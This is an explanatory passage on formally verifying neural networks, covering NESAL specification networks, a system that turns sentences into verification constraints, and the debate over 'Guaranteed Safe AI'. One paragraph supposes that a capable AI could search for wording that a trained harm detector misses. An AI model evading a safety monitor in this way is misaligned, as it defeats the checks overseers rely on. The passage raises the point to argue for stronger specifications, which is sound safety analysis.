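A proof in NESAL shows that f agrees with g in one direction, which is not the same as braking at stop signs. Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each image: r is how red the most prominent object is, and s is how close its shape is to an octagon. In the training photographs for both networks, every stop sign is new and bright red, and nothing else is red. Both networks have learned to look only at the colour:

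- g answers "yes" when ReLU(r − 0.5) > 0.
- f brakes when ReLU(r − 0.4) > 0.

A counterexample would need r > 0.5 for g to output "yes" and r ≤ 0.4 for f not to brake. No number meets both conditions, so the verifier correctly reports that the property holds. But for a faded stop sign with r = 0.3 and s = 1, g outputs "no" and the car drives on. For a red billboard with r = 0.9 and s = 0, g outputs "yes" and the car brakes unnecessarily.

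To avoid systematic errors, Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data and preferably using a different architecture. This makes a shared mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the example, both sets of photographs could lack faded signs even if they came from different countries.

Errors in g can also produce false alarms. If f had learned to recognise octagons, it would correctly ignore the billboard, but the verifier would report it as a counterexample. A person would then have to look at the image to find out which network was wrong.

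The proof does give a useful guarantee if the error rate of g is known. Whenever f misses a real stop sign, g must have missed it too, since otherwise f would have braked. If g misses at most 1% of the stop signs that cars encounter, f also misses at most 1%. A tester could estimate the miss rate of f from labelled photographs without any proof, but a specification network can be reused. A regulator could test one detector thoroughly, and each manufacturer would then only have to prove that its own network brakes whenever the detector outputs "yes". Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies could provide such networks.

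A manufacturer could also avoid the verification by installing g in the car and making the car brake whenever g outputs "yes". The property would then be true by construction, but the car would have to run a second network and would still miss the faded sign.

### From a sentence to a constraint on one image

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, use learned models before verification instead of inside the formula. Their system takes a network, one input and a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." It then works in five steps:

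1. A language model extracts the object, "bird beak", and the action, "occlude".
2. A second model, which finds objects from a verbal description, draws a box around the beak in this particular photograph.
3. The user approves the box or rejects it. If the user rejects it, the system returns "unknown".
4. A program turns the box and the action into a constraint on pixels.
5. An ordinary verifier checks the constraint.

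The resulting property is a form of local robustness:

∀x′ ∈ B(x, box) N(x′) = N(x)

where B(x, box) contains the versions of the photograph x with the beak masked. For tables of data, the second step is just a lookup, because each column already has a name such as "age". The paper also describes a version for sound recordings but does not implement the component that would locate sounds.

The evaluation used a table of 1,000 loan customers and a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The researchers judged by hand whether each result was right. Depending on the model and settings, the language models identified the correct object or column in 85% to 98% of cases and the correct action in 95% to 100%. Finding the object in a photograph was harder:

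| Setting of the object detector | Correct |
|---|---|
| Strict, detailed description | 23% |
| Strict, short description | 38% |
| Loose, either kind of description | 55% |
| At least one of the four settings correct | 83% |

Reaching the 83% would require someone to choose the right box among the results of the different settings. A person could do this during the approval step, but it would take time for every photograph. These scores measure only the translation. The paper shows a complete run that ended in a counterexample, but it has no table of how many properties the verifier proved or refuted. Elboher and colleagues left a user study to future work.

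They write that the system preserves soundness and completeness. That is true of the final query but not of the sentence, which requires the bird to be classified *correctly*, while the formula requires only that the label stay the same. The bird classifier in the experiments is about 75% accurate, so for roughly a quarter of photographs the system could prove that the network keeps giving the wrong label. A user who knows the species can check for this by looking at the original label.

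Translation can also go wrong in simpler cases. The paper's example constraint for a rule about applicants "younger than 50" is age ≤ 50, which includes people who are exactly 50.

The user sees the box before the verifier starts and can spot an error in it, whereas an error in a NESAL specification network can go unnoticed in a proof about all images. But the approved box applies to only one photograph, so the system can't prove anything about beaks in general.

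### Specifications of harm

The same problem is central to a debate about much more capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach requires a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Wing, who proposed adding a description of the data to the basic question of verification, is a co-author.

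"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 2 is a specification in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets. Level 4 is a logical formula with neural networks for some of its concepts, as in the specification language NESAL. Level 7 would encode everything that people might want in every situation.

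Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so a precise specification needs a very detailed model of the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that "harm" is vague, since people disagree about some cases no matter how much they know.

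A proxy such as a trained harm detector may match people's judgement in ordinary conversations and still fail once a system optimises against it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target). A capable system that is trying to give forbidden advice could search for wording that the detector misses. Its specification may therefore have to be far more accurate than one for a traffic sign classifier, where difficult inputs such as faded stop signs occur by accident.

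The proposal answers this in several ways. One is to specify a condition stricter than safety but easier to define, and another is to specify the whole system, as Seshia and colleagues recommend. Dalrymple and colleagues also list devices that can be specified without a general definition of harm, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They expect AI to help write specifications, for example by finding cases in which two candidate definitions disagree. They point out that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should do.

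Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about systems of symbols, not the physical world. Engineers proved that the software of a Mars lander was free of certain faults, but not that the lander would land. Dickson doubts that anyone can define misinformation, because a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. For DNA, Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating an entire human body over several years. A reply posted with the essay calls this a straw man, since the proposal was to block certain known pathogens.

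In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather spend the time analysing specific threats directly. Hatfield-Dodds also describes networks with a few billion weights as far too large for formal tools. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 was much smaller.

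Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be correct without being exact. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This would require modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, much as the red-pixel rule makes a car brake at tail lights. It wouldn't cover all harm from DNA, because, as Dickson's essay mentions, someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell.

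Ammann also suggests proving only that a system stays in states from which a simple backup controller can return it to safety. For a power grid, engineers can define such states by voltages and frequencies. Ammann concedes that chatbots are a poor fit, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Both sides therefore agree about chatbots and disagree mainly about how many important risks have usable definitions.

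Dalrymple went on to lead a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In 2025 the agency dropped a planned project to develop the machine-learning part. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies would probably develop many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. As AI agents take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. The programme therefore funds tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how the public can help decide which risks are acceptable.

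One kind of specification in the plan limits how likely a harmful outcome is compared with doing nothing. It could have the form

P(harm if the system acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε

This separates the harm a system causes from harm that would have happened anyway, but "harm" still needs a definition. The programme focuses first on cybersecurity, where many requirements don't involve words like "harm". For example, "The program never reads outside its allocated memory" refers only to the program's states.
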